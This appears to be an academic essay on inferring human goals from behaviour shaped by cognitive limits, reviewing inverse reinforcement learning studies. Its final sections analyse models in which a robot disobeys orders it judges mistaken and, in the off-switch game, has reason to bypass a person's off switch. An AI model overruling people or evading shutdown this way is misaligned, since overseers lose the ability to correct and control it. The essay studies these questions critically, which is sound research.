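They tested the algorithms on twelve simulated demonstrators. One was optimal and five were biased: one was short-sighted, one overconfident, one underconfident, and two gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Of these last two, one foresaw that it would be tempted and took a detour to avoid the temptation, while the other went straight to it. The remaining demonstrators were noisy versions of the first six.

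| Learner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67% |
| Network that assumes a noisily rational demonstrator | 80% |
| Algorithm 1 | 90% |
| Algorithm 2 | 86% |
| Algorithm 2 without the training on an optimal planner | 3% |
| Exact planner in place of a network, assuming near-optimal behavior | 72% |

When both learners used a network, learning the planner clearly beat assuming the wrong one. But without its starting assumption, Algorithm 2 earned almost nothing (3 percent), as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

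Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because the network planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator was optimal, a learner with an exact planner earned 98 percent of the maximum, while the two algorithms earned about 87 and 86 percent. The researchers concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

That conclusion rests on a demonstrator who had no biases to learn. The exact planner did worse than both algorithms on average across all twelve demonstrators, but it also did well with some of the biased ones. When the two demonstrators that overvalued immediate rewards made no random errors, the exact planner earned 96 and 97 percent from them, compared with 91 and 92 percent for Algorithm 1. So its low average probably comes mostly from the demonstrators that made random errors, and a learner can allow for random errors without learning anything about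 cognitive limits.

Real people would be harder to learn from. Nobody provides 8,000 demonstrations of the same kind of task, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. A learner that worked out how someone plans at chess could be quite wrong about how they plan for retirement. Algorithm 1 also needs somebody to say what the person wanted on most of the tasks, which is part of what it is supposed to infer.

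Shah and colleagues suggest a middle ground between writing the model of human limits by hand and learning it freely. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose resource rationality as that middle ground. The learner would assume that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, and would learn the rest. This might rule out an explanation that a preference for simplicity can't, that people carefully work out the worst move, because doing so is a poor use of anyone's time. It would also give more weight to choices that people made after longer thought.

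Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out in practice. A researcher might show that a habit made good use of limited computation in the environment where people evolved, but this assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. Resource rationality also has the same gap as Russell's assumption, because a person who gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does uses her limited computation perfectly.

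### When the planner is known and the goal is not

Even a learner that overcame all this and knew exactly how a person makes decisions might not know that person's goal. In an example from the economist Bernheim, a person scores each option on two measures, u and s. She discards every option whose u is below some threshold, then picks the remaining option with the highest s.

This description fits at least three people. The first cares about u, and s measures how much an option catches her eye, so she takes the most eye-catching option that is good enough. The second cares about s, and u measures how much an option catches her eye, so she takes the best of the options she notices. The third cares about both and struggles to reconcile them. A machine designed to help would raise u for the first and s for the second, but it is unclear what it should do for the third.

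Bernheim sees the same ambiguity when people give extra weight to the present. Economists often treat a person's long-run plan as her real preference and her impatience as a mistake, but the same choices fit someone who is happiest living in the moment and overthinks when she plans ahead. Bernheim accepts that addiction is different, because there is independent evidence that addictive drugs disrupt the brain's system for predicting rewards.

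### Is there a goal underneath?

These difficulties all concern how to find a person's goal. A deeper objection is that, for some choices, the person may not have one. Economists have debated this since they began to treat inconsistent choices as mistakes. On a widely held view, an adviser should work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. To do this, the adviser needs a model of the person's limits in order to correct for them.

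Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell. They find no psychological evidence for such an agent. Psychologists have to explain people's consistent choices as well as their inconsistent ones.

In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already been given the mug and could sell it back wanted $7.12. The difference is hard to justify, but the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

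Another example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his attention, knowledge, intelligence or self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If his reasons don't settle how to weigh health against pleasure, he can take whichever is in front without making an error. In that case, removing Joe's limits would not reveal a hidden preference.

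Their last example shows how a coherent answer can be something a person creates. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices between gambles:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
- An 11 percent chance of $500,000, or a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000.

Like many people, Savage wanted the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. No one who maximizes expected utility could want both. Write u for the value of each prize, in millions of dollars, and set u(0) = 0. The first preference requires

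u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.89 u(0.5), or 0.11 u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5)

and the second requires 0.10 u(2.5) > 0.11 u(0.5). Savage thought it over, changed his mind about the second choice and said that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he could as well have changed his mind about the first. He found a way to be consistent, but that doesn't show that the consistent preference was there all along.

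Their argument leaves much of the case for modeling cognitive limits intact. They accept that people make real mistakes when they compare complicated energy tariffs. Every supplier offers the same energy and nobody wants to pay more for it, yet many customers fail to find the cheapest deal. Lee Sedol's losing moves were also mistakes if he only wanted to win, because the rules of Go determine who won. The objection applies when there is no such standard for what counts as a mistake, as with the cake and the fruit, and probably with much of city design.

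Infante and colleagues also allow an adviser to adjust a person's choices to fit a model. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have to build consistent preferences out of inconsistent answers to an old survey, but she shouldn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. A machine could likewise use an inferred reward function without treating it as what the person really wants.

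Others think the idea of correcting people's preferences doesn't require the inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An adviser could ask which of a person's preferences fit together without assuming that a perfect reasoner inside her produced them. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't determine which preferences to correct, since Joe could make his fit together by always taking the cake or by always taking the fruit.

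### Mistakes without hidden preferences

Bernheim defends behavioral welfare economics, the field that Infante and colleagues criticize, but he doesn't believe in ready-made true preferences either. He thinks people weigh the many aspects of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weights can change with the context. He therefore defines a mistake without mentioning preferences. A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstands her options, given the information she has, and would choose another available option if she understood them.

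His example, from earlier work with Antonio Rangel, is an American in London who looks left and steps in front of a bus, although he knows that traffic comes from the right. He would probably thank someone who pulled him back. Both parts of the definition matter. A woman who picks a box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas has misunderstood her options, but she has made no mistake if it contains pears and she would have picked it for the pears.

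After setting mistakes aside, Bernheim handles conflicting choices with a rule that he and Rangel proposed in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. The rule counts one option as better than another for a person if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, the rule never produces a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. It also never overrules a choice that the adviser has accepted as valid.

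The rule often gives only a partial answer. If one person valued the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, and understood the situation both times, Bernheim would conclude only that the mug is worth between those amounts to them. Joe takes the cake on some days and the fruit on others, so the rule doesn't rank them.

In the example of the apple and the cake, the woman takes the apple when the cake is down the corridor and the cake when both are next to her. If both choices count, neither food is better. If she did not realize that the corridor led to a cake, her first choice was based on a misunderstanding, and only her choice of the cake counts. A learner therefore needs evidence of what she understood. Bernheim suggests tracking people's eyes or asking them factual questions, such as what they think is in the box.

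Suppose a man never orders salad, and an economist claims that he prefers it but orders other food out of habit. Bernheim rejects this claim if there is no setting in which the man would break the habit. By this standard, a machine that attributes someone's choices to a cognitive limit should be able to identify a situation in which the limit would not apply and the person would choose differently.

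*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* applies a similar doubt to value learning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale. A person might have to choose between a democracy where she risks poverty and a rich country without political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not consider them equal. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

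They propose that a learner model three steps. A person judges her options by separate standards, such as honesty or beauty, then weighs these judgments against each other as far as she can, and finally decides what to do. A learner could then attribute a bad decision to limited computation while leaving a conflict between values unresolved. They still link preferences to how people would act if they were more thoughtful and better informed, an idea close to the one Infante and colleagues attack. But they don't assume that more thought would always produce an answer.

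These accounts agree about Lee and disagree about Joe.

| Account | What counts as a mistake | Lee's losing moves, if he only wanted to win | Joe taking whichever food is in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting preferences by removing limits | A choice the person would not make with unlimited attention, knowledge, ability and self-control | Mistakes | A mistake on some days |
| Infante and colleagues | A choice that does worse by a standard nobody disputes | Mistakes | Not a mistake |
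| Bernheim | A choice based on a misunderstanding that the person would reverse if she understood | Mistakes | Not a mistake if he knows what both foods are |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | A choice that more thought and information would change | Mistakes | Not a mistake if he has no common scale for health and pleasure |

We can sometimes tell these cases apart directly by removing the suspected limit and seeing whether the person chooses differently. Someone could tell the woman with the apple that there is a cake at the end of the corridor. If she then fetches it, she had not thought far enough ahead. If she keeps the apple, she may dislike the corridor. If her choice depends on which food the speaker mentions first, she may have no settled preference for a machine to find.

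This test also needs a normative assumption. Christiano's table already lists how she would respond to being told, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers that behavior too. The learner has to assume that her better-informed choices are closer to what she wants. Most people would accept that for a cake. But nobody can show her how each career or city would turn out, so for those choices the machine would have to act on a model of her limits that it can't check this way.

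## How a wrong model of limits distorts the inferred goal

A machine that can't check its model of a person's limits will probably get part of it wrong. Some of these errors barely change the inferred goal, while others reverse it.

### What the wrong model costs

Chan and colleagues measured how much a learner benefits from a correct model of human limits and how much a wrong one hurts it. They used simulated people because nobody can observe a real person's reward function to check what the learner inferred. Asking people what they want doesn't solve this problem, since the biases that distort their choices may also distort their answers.

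The simulated people moved among ten states, with two actions in each. Three states carried rewards, and each reward had four possible values, so the learner had 64 reward functions to choose from. Chan and colleagues created eight kinds of irrational planner, each by changing one part of the formula for value. Some planners looked only a few steps ahead or discounted later rewards too steeply. Others were too optimistic or misjudged how much control they had over chance events.

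The learner's score was its log loss, −ln P(true reward function | behavior), where lower is better. A learner that ignored the behavior and considered all 64 reward functions equally likely would score ln 64, or about 4.2.

A learner that treated all these people as noisily rational did far worse than one that knew their bias. Sometimes it did worse than if it had ignored their behavior. Whether the learner had the right model mattered much more than which bias the person had.

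Learning from the beginner at Go, who captures the stone whether or not she wants territory, can be worse than not learning. After five captures, the observer who assumes noisy rationality has a log loss of 9.1 if she wants territory and almost zero if she doesn't, an average of about 4.5. Someone who never watched her play would keep the probability that she wants territory at 50 percent and have a log loss of 0.7 in both cases.

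### Why mistakes can reveal more than perfect planning

When the learner knew the person's bias, it could often infer more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true of seven of the eight biases, at some strength of each. The exception was the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

A perfect planner may act the same way under many different reward functions. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a reward of 4 lies on the far side of a hole in the ice, and a smaller reward is closer. A perfect planner always goes around the hole to the larger reward, so an observer can't tell whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. Someone who plans five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing.

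A driving simulation gave a similar result. A driver wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the learner had to work out which of four possible weights the driver put on keeping up speed. The learner knew how far ahead the driver planned.

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability for the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

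The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight on speed, so the learner did no better than guessing. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead left the road to overtake if they put enough weight on speed. The log losses are almost exactly what we would expect if the learner could sort the four weights into two pairs when the driver planned three steps ahead, and could tell one weight from the other three when the driver planned five.

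Random slips can be informative too. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between nothing and something she values. A perfectly rational person takes it every time, however much she values it. A noisily rational person with T = 1 takes it 73 percent of the time if it is worth 1 to her and 95 percent of the time if it is worth 3, so the frequency shows how much she values it. For this reason, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes experts who never vary their behavior.

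A helper may not need this extra information. A perfect planner would fetch the cake worth 10 whether the apple was worth 2 or nothing. The short-sighted woman who takes the apple shows that she likes apples but reveals nothing about the cake. A machine that could fetch either food would learn more useful information from the perfect planner. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to robots, but this would help only if the nearby rewards were the ones in doubt.

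### How close the model has to be

Chan and colleagues also gave the learner models of human bias that were only roughly right. In many cases, a learner given the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The kind of bias could also be slightly wrong. Some simulated people stopped planning after a fixed number of steps, while others discounted later rewards too steeply. A learner that modeled one of these biases as the other still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

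The example of the apple and the cake suggests that a wrong estimate of the woman's foresight misleads the learner only when something important lies between the assumed limit and the real one. Suppose she looks one step ahead and the learner thinks she looks three. If the cake is five steps away, the learner correctly assumes she didn't see it, and doesn't take her choice of the apple as a sign that she prefers it. If the cake is two steps away, the learner wrongly assumes she saw it and infers that she prefers the apple.

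The noisily rational learner in these comparisons was also at a disadvantage because Chan and colleagues set its temperature to 0.1, which assumes that people almost never make serious mistakes. If the cake is worth 8 more to the woman than the apple, a learner that assumes T = 8 gives her a 27 percent chance of taking the apple anyway. At T = 1 the chance is 0.03 percent, and at T = 0.1 it is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, so a single mistake is enough to convince the learner that she prefers apples.

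Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), tested whether a better temperature could make up for a missing model of bias. They had simulated people pursue known goals, then chose the temperature that best fitted their behavior. This improved the learner's inferences about short-sighted people, but not about overoptimistic ones, and the learner often still did much worse than one that knew the true bias. When people were extremely short-sighted, the noisily rational model could predict their behavior well and still identify their goals poorly, because many reward functions fitted that behavior equally well.

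Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating people's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. A learner that assumes a lot of noise revises its estimate of the goal slowly, so a few mistakes don't mislead it much. Fitting the noise level, or temperature, to people's behavior also helped in a small study where seven people steered through a grid with slippery controls.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a related idea to RLHF, the method of training AI systems on human feedback. It recommends adjusting the assumed reliability for each piece of feedback rather than for each situation. If a question tends to mislead people, a learner that distrusts every answer to it will also ignore the people who were not misled.

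### Small modeling errors and large reward errors

These simulations don't guarantee that a more accurate model of a person will lead to a more accurate reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

In their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives the reward

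r(a) = a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ)

The learner has to infer θ, which is also between 0 and 1. High numbers are best for someone whose θ is near 1, and low numbers for someone whose θ is near 0. The learner assumes the person choosing is noisily rational, sees her pick 1, and infers that her θ is near 1.

The learner's model of her is almost right, but it misses one quirk. If her θ is below 0.001, she gives a tiny interval around the number 1 a billion times its normal weight. Someone who knew about the quirk and saw her pick 1 would infer that θ is near 0. The interval can be as narrow as we like. If it is 10⁻¹² wide, she picks a number inside it only about three times in 10,000, so the learner's model describes nearly all of her behavior correctly.

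Hong and colleagues prove that a quirk like this exists for any set of observations and any assumed model, provided that actions can vary continuously. But the quirk has to affect exactly the actions the learner happens to observe. They reasonably consider this unlikely in practice, since an adversary would have to arrange it.

They also prove a more encouraging result. Under two conditions,

expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

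Here θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function, and θ̃ for the learner's estimate of them. D is the average difference between the person's behavior and the model's prediction, measured by KL divergence. The constant c is larger when behavior responds more sharply to changes in the reward. If c = 1 and D = 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2. Because the bound applies to the squared error, the learner would have to cut D to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the error itself.

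One condition is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, means roughly that as a reward increases, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. This is true of most simple preferences. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding won't make her more likely to choose vanilla.

Yet ordinary planning can break the second condition. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. This would happen if going up led to a choice between prizes worth θ and 10 − θ, and another direction led to a prize worth 6.

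Hong and colleagues tested the bound with simulated biases and with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about guiding a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of models of the players, ranging from near-perfect play to that imitation. As the models became more like the actual players, the learner's estimate of where they wanted to land improved steadily.

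That is good evidence against sudden failures in this game. But the learner only had to infer one number, the position of the pad, and was already given that the players wanted to land there. With so few explanations available, it couldn't mistake a limit for an unrelated preference.

### Errors that change what the machine would recommend

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticize both of Hong and colleagues' conditions. More than one reward function usually fits the data best, and Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity holds. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error by the distance between two sets of numbers. A reward function that makes the cake worth 0.01 more than the apple is very close to one that makes it worth 0.01 less, but maximizing them leads to different choices of food.

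Skalse and Abate compare how two reward functions rank all possible policies. The distance between the functions is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are opposite. By this measure, some errors are harmless, while others can be very damaging even when tiny.

Assuming the wrong temperature (T) in the noisily rational model is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the mistake only multiplies every reward by the same number, so the learner still recovers the right ranking. Suppose a person chooses cake over an apple nine times out of ten. A learner that assumes T = 1 infers that the cake is worth 2.2 more than the apple, and one that assumes T = 2 infers 4.4 more, but both would give her the cake.

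This seems to conflict with what Ghosal and colleagues found. But Skalse and Abate assume that the learner has unlimited data and that the person really is noisily rational, while Ghosal and colleagues' learner had only a few pieces of feedback, so one mistake could mislead it. The multiplication can also matter if the machine already knows one of the costs. If fetching the cake costs 3 on the person's true scale, the learner that infers the cake is worth 2.2 will leave it and the learner that infers 4.4 will fetch it.

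Errors about how much a person discounts the future are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, it can't guarantee a reward function within 0.5 of the true one, a distance they describe as very large. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about how the person thinks her actions affect the world. These theorems cover both the optimal and the noisily rational models.

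A loan shows how a small error can do this. Suppose a woman should value money one year from now at 91 percent of money today, but she is slightly short-sighted and values it at 90 percent. She accepts an offer of $90,010 today in exchange for paying back $100,000 in a year. To her the loan seems worth

90,010 − 0.90 × 100,000 = $10

but by the standard she should use, it is worth

90,010 − 0.91 × 100,000 = −$990

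A learner that assumes she discounts correctly will conclude that the loan is good for her. To explain her choice, it might infer that having the money now is worth about $91,010 to her. This is only about 1 percent off, so the inferred reward is close to the true one by Hong and colleagues' measure, but the error is large enough to make the learner judge a bad loan to be good.

The error matters here because the amounts are large and nearly cancel. If she had been choosing between $10 now and $20 in a year, a difference of one percentage point would not have changed anything. Skalse and Abate's theorems show that some reward functions lead to large errors, not that most do. They suggest a learner could avoid the worst cases by ruling out some reward functions in advance, as long as it didn't rule out the true one.

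Skalse and Abate also prove that a small difference between a person's behavior and the model's predictions can have a large effect on the inferred goal, even if the model has the right discount rate. This is most worrying for hard decisions. For example, the person who picks the better of two options only 52.5 percent of the time might also have a slight habit of picking whichever option comes first. If the better one usually comes second, she might pick it only 49 percent of the time. A learner that didn't account for this habit would infer that she prefers the worse option, and more data would make it more confident. When people choose a career or a city, the stakes are high and their behavior is likely to favor the better option only slightly.

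### When a limit looks like a taste

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging catches her eye. She doesn't notice a plainer packet that is cheaper and has more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes bright packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

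The robot assumes she is noisily rational, so it compares the packet she bought with every other option it thinks she considered. Suppose that before she buys anything, the robot thinks the bright packet is equally likely to be worth 3 more to her than the plain one or 3 less. If it knows she saw only the bright packet, it learns nothing about which she prefers, because she would have bought that packet either way. If it thinks she saw both and T = 1, one purchase raises the probability that she prefers the bright packet to 95 percent, and a second raises it to 99.8 percent.

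Freedman and colleagues simulated errors like this in four grids where a robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. They chose at random which routes the person could consider and which ones the robot thought she could. The table shows how much reward the robot lost, on average, compared with a robot that knew her real options. A negative number means the error happened to help.

| Did the person consider the best route? | The robot's mistake about her options | Average loss |
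|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added some | −0.04 |
| Yes | Left some out and added others | −0.001 |
| No | Added some | 0.23 |
| No | Left some out and added others | 2.06 |

In at least half of the trials of every kind, the mistake did no harm. The high average in the last row comes from a few trials with large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. In one example, the person could consider only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot didn't know about the route she had rejected, and it wrongly thought she could have taken several shorter routes with less lava. Since her choice was the worst of the options the robot thought she had, it inferred that she wanted a long route through lava.

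Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume people had many options, because a longer list is more likely to include the bad ones they rejected. This would prevent the worst disasters, but it would not help the shopper, because the robot's mistake was to add a packet she never saw to her list of options. People with limited attention often miss the best option, but Freedman and colleagues chose the options at random, so their averages do not show how often real people do this.

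Limited attention can produce the same kind of error in driving. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (October 2025) models drivers who decide which objects to think about and then plan as though nothing else were on the road. Thinking about each object takes one point of mental effort, and drivers can also habitually notice or ignore some kinds of object. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for example, might tend to ignore ice. If this habit makes each ice patch 10 points harder to notice, the driver will usually notice a patch only if doing so improves the plan by more than 11 points.

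The researchers simulated 100 trips by such a driver and gave them to an IRL learner built on the assumption that drivers notice everything. They also gave it the true rewards for reaching the goal and the penalties for hitting cones and parked cars. To account for the driver's repeated ice crossings, the learner could adjust the amount of noise and the discount rate, or add a bonus for driving on ice. Real drivers don't seek out ice, but this learner could not represent a driver who hadn't noticed it.

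Even with the invented bonus, the learner couldn't reproduce the driver's behavior. It drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the learner crossed the first and mostly avoided the second.

Designers can at least see from poor predictions like these that something is wrong. But a learner with more freedom to invent rewards could fit the mistakes perfectly, as in the corridor example. Steinhardt and Evans describe another case in which a learner predicts behavior well but explains it wrongly. Someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that thinks she enjoys boring work will predict her behavior correctly 99 percent of the time. A learner that understands her goal but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it might predict less accurately. They also mention a person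 who keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them. IRL might infer that the person's goal is to reset passwords.

With the correct model of attention, the researchers could estimate simulated drivers' habits from their behavior. The estimates were accurate for ice and cones but less so for parked cars, because hitting a parked car is so bad that drivers usually notice one whatever their habits. In these tests the learner already knew the drivers' goals. Inferring goals and habits together would be harder, since a driver who crosses ice might be inattentive or might, in principle, enjoy it.

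### Whether a rough model is better than none

When a person makes systematic mistakes, a rough model of her limits is usually better than assuming she is noisily rational. Chan and colleagues' simulations support this most directly, and the examples suggest a reason. A learner that overlooks a limit treats uninformative choices as evidence, whereas wrongly assuming a limit often only makes it ignore evidence it could have used. Ignoring that evidence can still do harm, for example to someone who really does dislike corridors.

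A learner can benefit from considering a cognitive limit without being sure that the person has it. Suppose an observer of the beginner at Go thinks there is a 90 percent chance that she is noisily rational and a 10 percent chance that she looks only one step ahead, with some random noise in both cases. After five captures, this observer still thinks there is a 9 percent chance that she wants territory, compared with 0.01 percent for an observer who never considered short-sightedness. Further captures will not lower that probability below 9 percent. Steinhardt and Evans's more successful model of Alice, the procrastinator, likewise allowed for hyperbolic discounting without assuming it.

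An error about the kind of limit, or about what the person noticed, therefore matters more than an error about the amount of random noise. An error about the strength of a limit falls in between. It often does little harm, but it can reverse the conclusion when large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel out, or when the best option lies just beyond what the person could see.

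## When believing people limited leads a machine to overrule them

A wrong inference about what a person wants does no damage until a machine acts on it. A rough model of the person's limits usually improves the inference, but it also gives the machine a new way to explain an order it would not have given, which is that she couldn't foresee the consequences. If the machine then does what it infers she wants instead of what she ordered, it overrules her.

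### Doing better by disobeying

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when a robot should do this. In each round of their model, a person orders one of several actions, and the robot carries out either that action or another one. The value of an action a to her is

R(a) = θ · φ(a)

where φ(a) lists the features of the action and θ lists how much she cares about each. The robot's task is to maximize this value, but only she knows θ, so the robot has to learn it from her orders.

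Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it carries out the order. Its autonomy advantage is the average of R(robot's action) − R(ordered action). Whenever the robot obeys, the two actions are the same and the difference is zero, so

autonomy advantage = P(robot disobeys) × average gain when it disobeys

If a robot disobeys one order in five and gains 3 each time, its advantage is 0.6 per order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. Disobeying doesn't guarantee a gain, but the robot can only do better than an order by disobeying it. Perfect obedience therefore also leads to the human-level ceiling in Christiano's argument.

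Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the person is rational. If she never makes a mistake, her latest order is the best action under every θ the robot still considers possible, so no alternative can look better. If she does make mistakes, a robot that knows how she makes them will eventually learn θ, as long as it gave the true value some probability at the start. From then on it obeys an order only when that order is best. If she gives the best order 70 percent of the time, the robot ends up obeying 70 percent of the time.

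Simulations with ten possible actions and ten features showed the same pattern. Robots became less obedient as they learned. They eventually gained more from disobeying less reliable people, but the gains took longer to appear because those people's orders revealed less about what they wanted.

### When the robot is wrong about her

These results assume that the robot's model of the person is correct. Milli and colleagues warn that when it isn't, the "autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret".

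They first gave the robot a wrong estimate of how noisy the person's orders are. This made no difference to a robot that uses maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that makes her orders most probable and ignores any earlier beliefs about what she wants. But it can change the actions of the robot that would be best if its model were right, because that robot weighs her orders against its earlier beliefs.

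For example, a robot might start out 90 percent sure that a woman prefers coffee to tea, and assume that whichever drink she prefers is worth 1 unit more to her. She orders tea. If the robot assumes a temperature of 1 in the noisily rational model, her order raises the probability that she prefers tea from 10 percent to only 23 percent, and the robot brings coffee. If it assumes a temperature of 0.25, the probability rises to 86 percent and it brings tea. A robot that used maximum likelihood would bring tea in both cases.

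Ghosal and colleagues found that when a learner infers a goal, assuming people's choices are noisier than they are is usually safer than assuming they are less noisy, but this may not hold once the machine can refuse orders. A machine that models people as unreliable sticks to its earlier beliefs, and if those beliefs are wrong, it will overrule people who knew what they wanted.

Leaving out a feature the person cares about does more harm than including an irrelevant one. In the simulations, robots missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than they would have by following every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

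Missing features lead to disobedience, as an example with tea shows. A robot that represents only temperature, and assumes that the tea's value rises or falls steadily with it, can explain why someone would want the hottest or coldest tea possible. It can't explain why someone would order lukewarm tea, so it will never carry out that order. With ten cups at different temperatures, it can make sense of only two of the ten possible orders.

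Milli and colleagues devised a test that lets a robot detect a bad model of a person's preferences. The robot obeys her first ten orders unconditionally and, for each one, works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence about her preferences. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always choose the ordered action, because it follows any single order that some value of the preference parameters θ could explain. If the robot's choices differ from the orders too often, it treats its model as wrong and keeps obeying. In simulations, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others.

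The simulated people were all noisily rational, though, and the robots' models correctly assumed this. The test can detect orders that the robot cannot explain, but it may be less useful for a robot that models human limits, because that robot can explain almost any order as a failure to think ahead.

### The woman who hates corridors

The earlier example of the apple and the cake shows how this could happen. The woman who takes the apple (worth 2) and leaves the cake (worth 10) down the corridor may look only one step ahead, or she may dislike the corridor. If that dislike has a value of −12, the cake is worth 10 − 12 = −2 after the walk, and she is right to take the apple. When both foods are next to her, she takes the cake whether she is short-sighted or dislikes the corridor.

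Now suppose a robot can carry her down the corridor to the cake. If she is short-sighted, this gains her 8. If she hates the corridor, it costs her 4. Let p be the probability the robot gives to short-sightedness. Then

expected gain from carrying her = 8p − 4(1 − p) = 12p − 4

This is positive when p is above 1/3. At p = 0.4, the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to her hating the corridor but still carries her down it, because the possible gain is twice the possible loss.

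In general, the robot overrules her when

p > loss / (gain + loss)

The larger the benefit the machine thinks a person is missing, the less sure it has to be that she is missing it before it overrules her. With a possible gain of 76 and a possible loss of 4, it would need to be only slightly more than 5 percent sure.

Watching her for longer would not help, because both women make the same choices in these situations. After she has chosen an apple a thousand times, p is still whatever the designers set it to at the start. If they left dislike of corridors out of the model, p is 1. The test with ten orders would not reveal the omission, because short-sightedness explains every choice of an apple.

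The robot could ask her. With p at one half, carrying her without asking is worth 2 on average. If she always answers correctly, asking is worth 4, because the robot carries her only when she would benefit. If she answers wrongly with probability e, whichever kind of person she is, asking is worth

½ × 8(1 − e) − ½ × 4e = 4 − 6e

This falls to 2 when e is 1/3. If she is wrong more often than that, a robot that only maximizes her expected reward should stop asking and carry her.

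### A toddler and an off switch

The robot's choice between carrying her, leaving her alone and asking has the same structure as a well-known model of whether a machine would let people switch it off, introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the model, a robot considers an action whose value U to a person is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

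If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, including disabling the switch. If the robot is already certain of U, any chance that she will decide wrongly gives it a reason to bypass her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to give the toddler a big red off switch. The car already has its instructions, and even if something were wrong with its driving, a toddler would be unlikely to understand the problem. They base this judgment on the child's limited reasoning, and note that it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

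They also derive how the robot should weigh its own uncertainty against the person's mistakes. Its belief about U has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and q(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead. The advantage of waiting for her is

σ² × E[q′(U)] − |μ| × P(she reverses the robot's choice)

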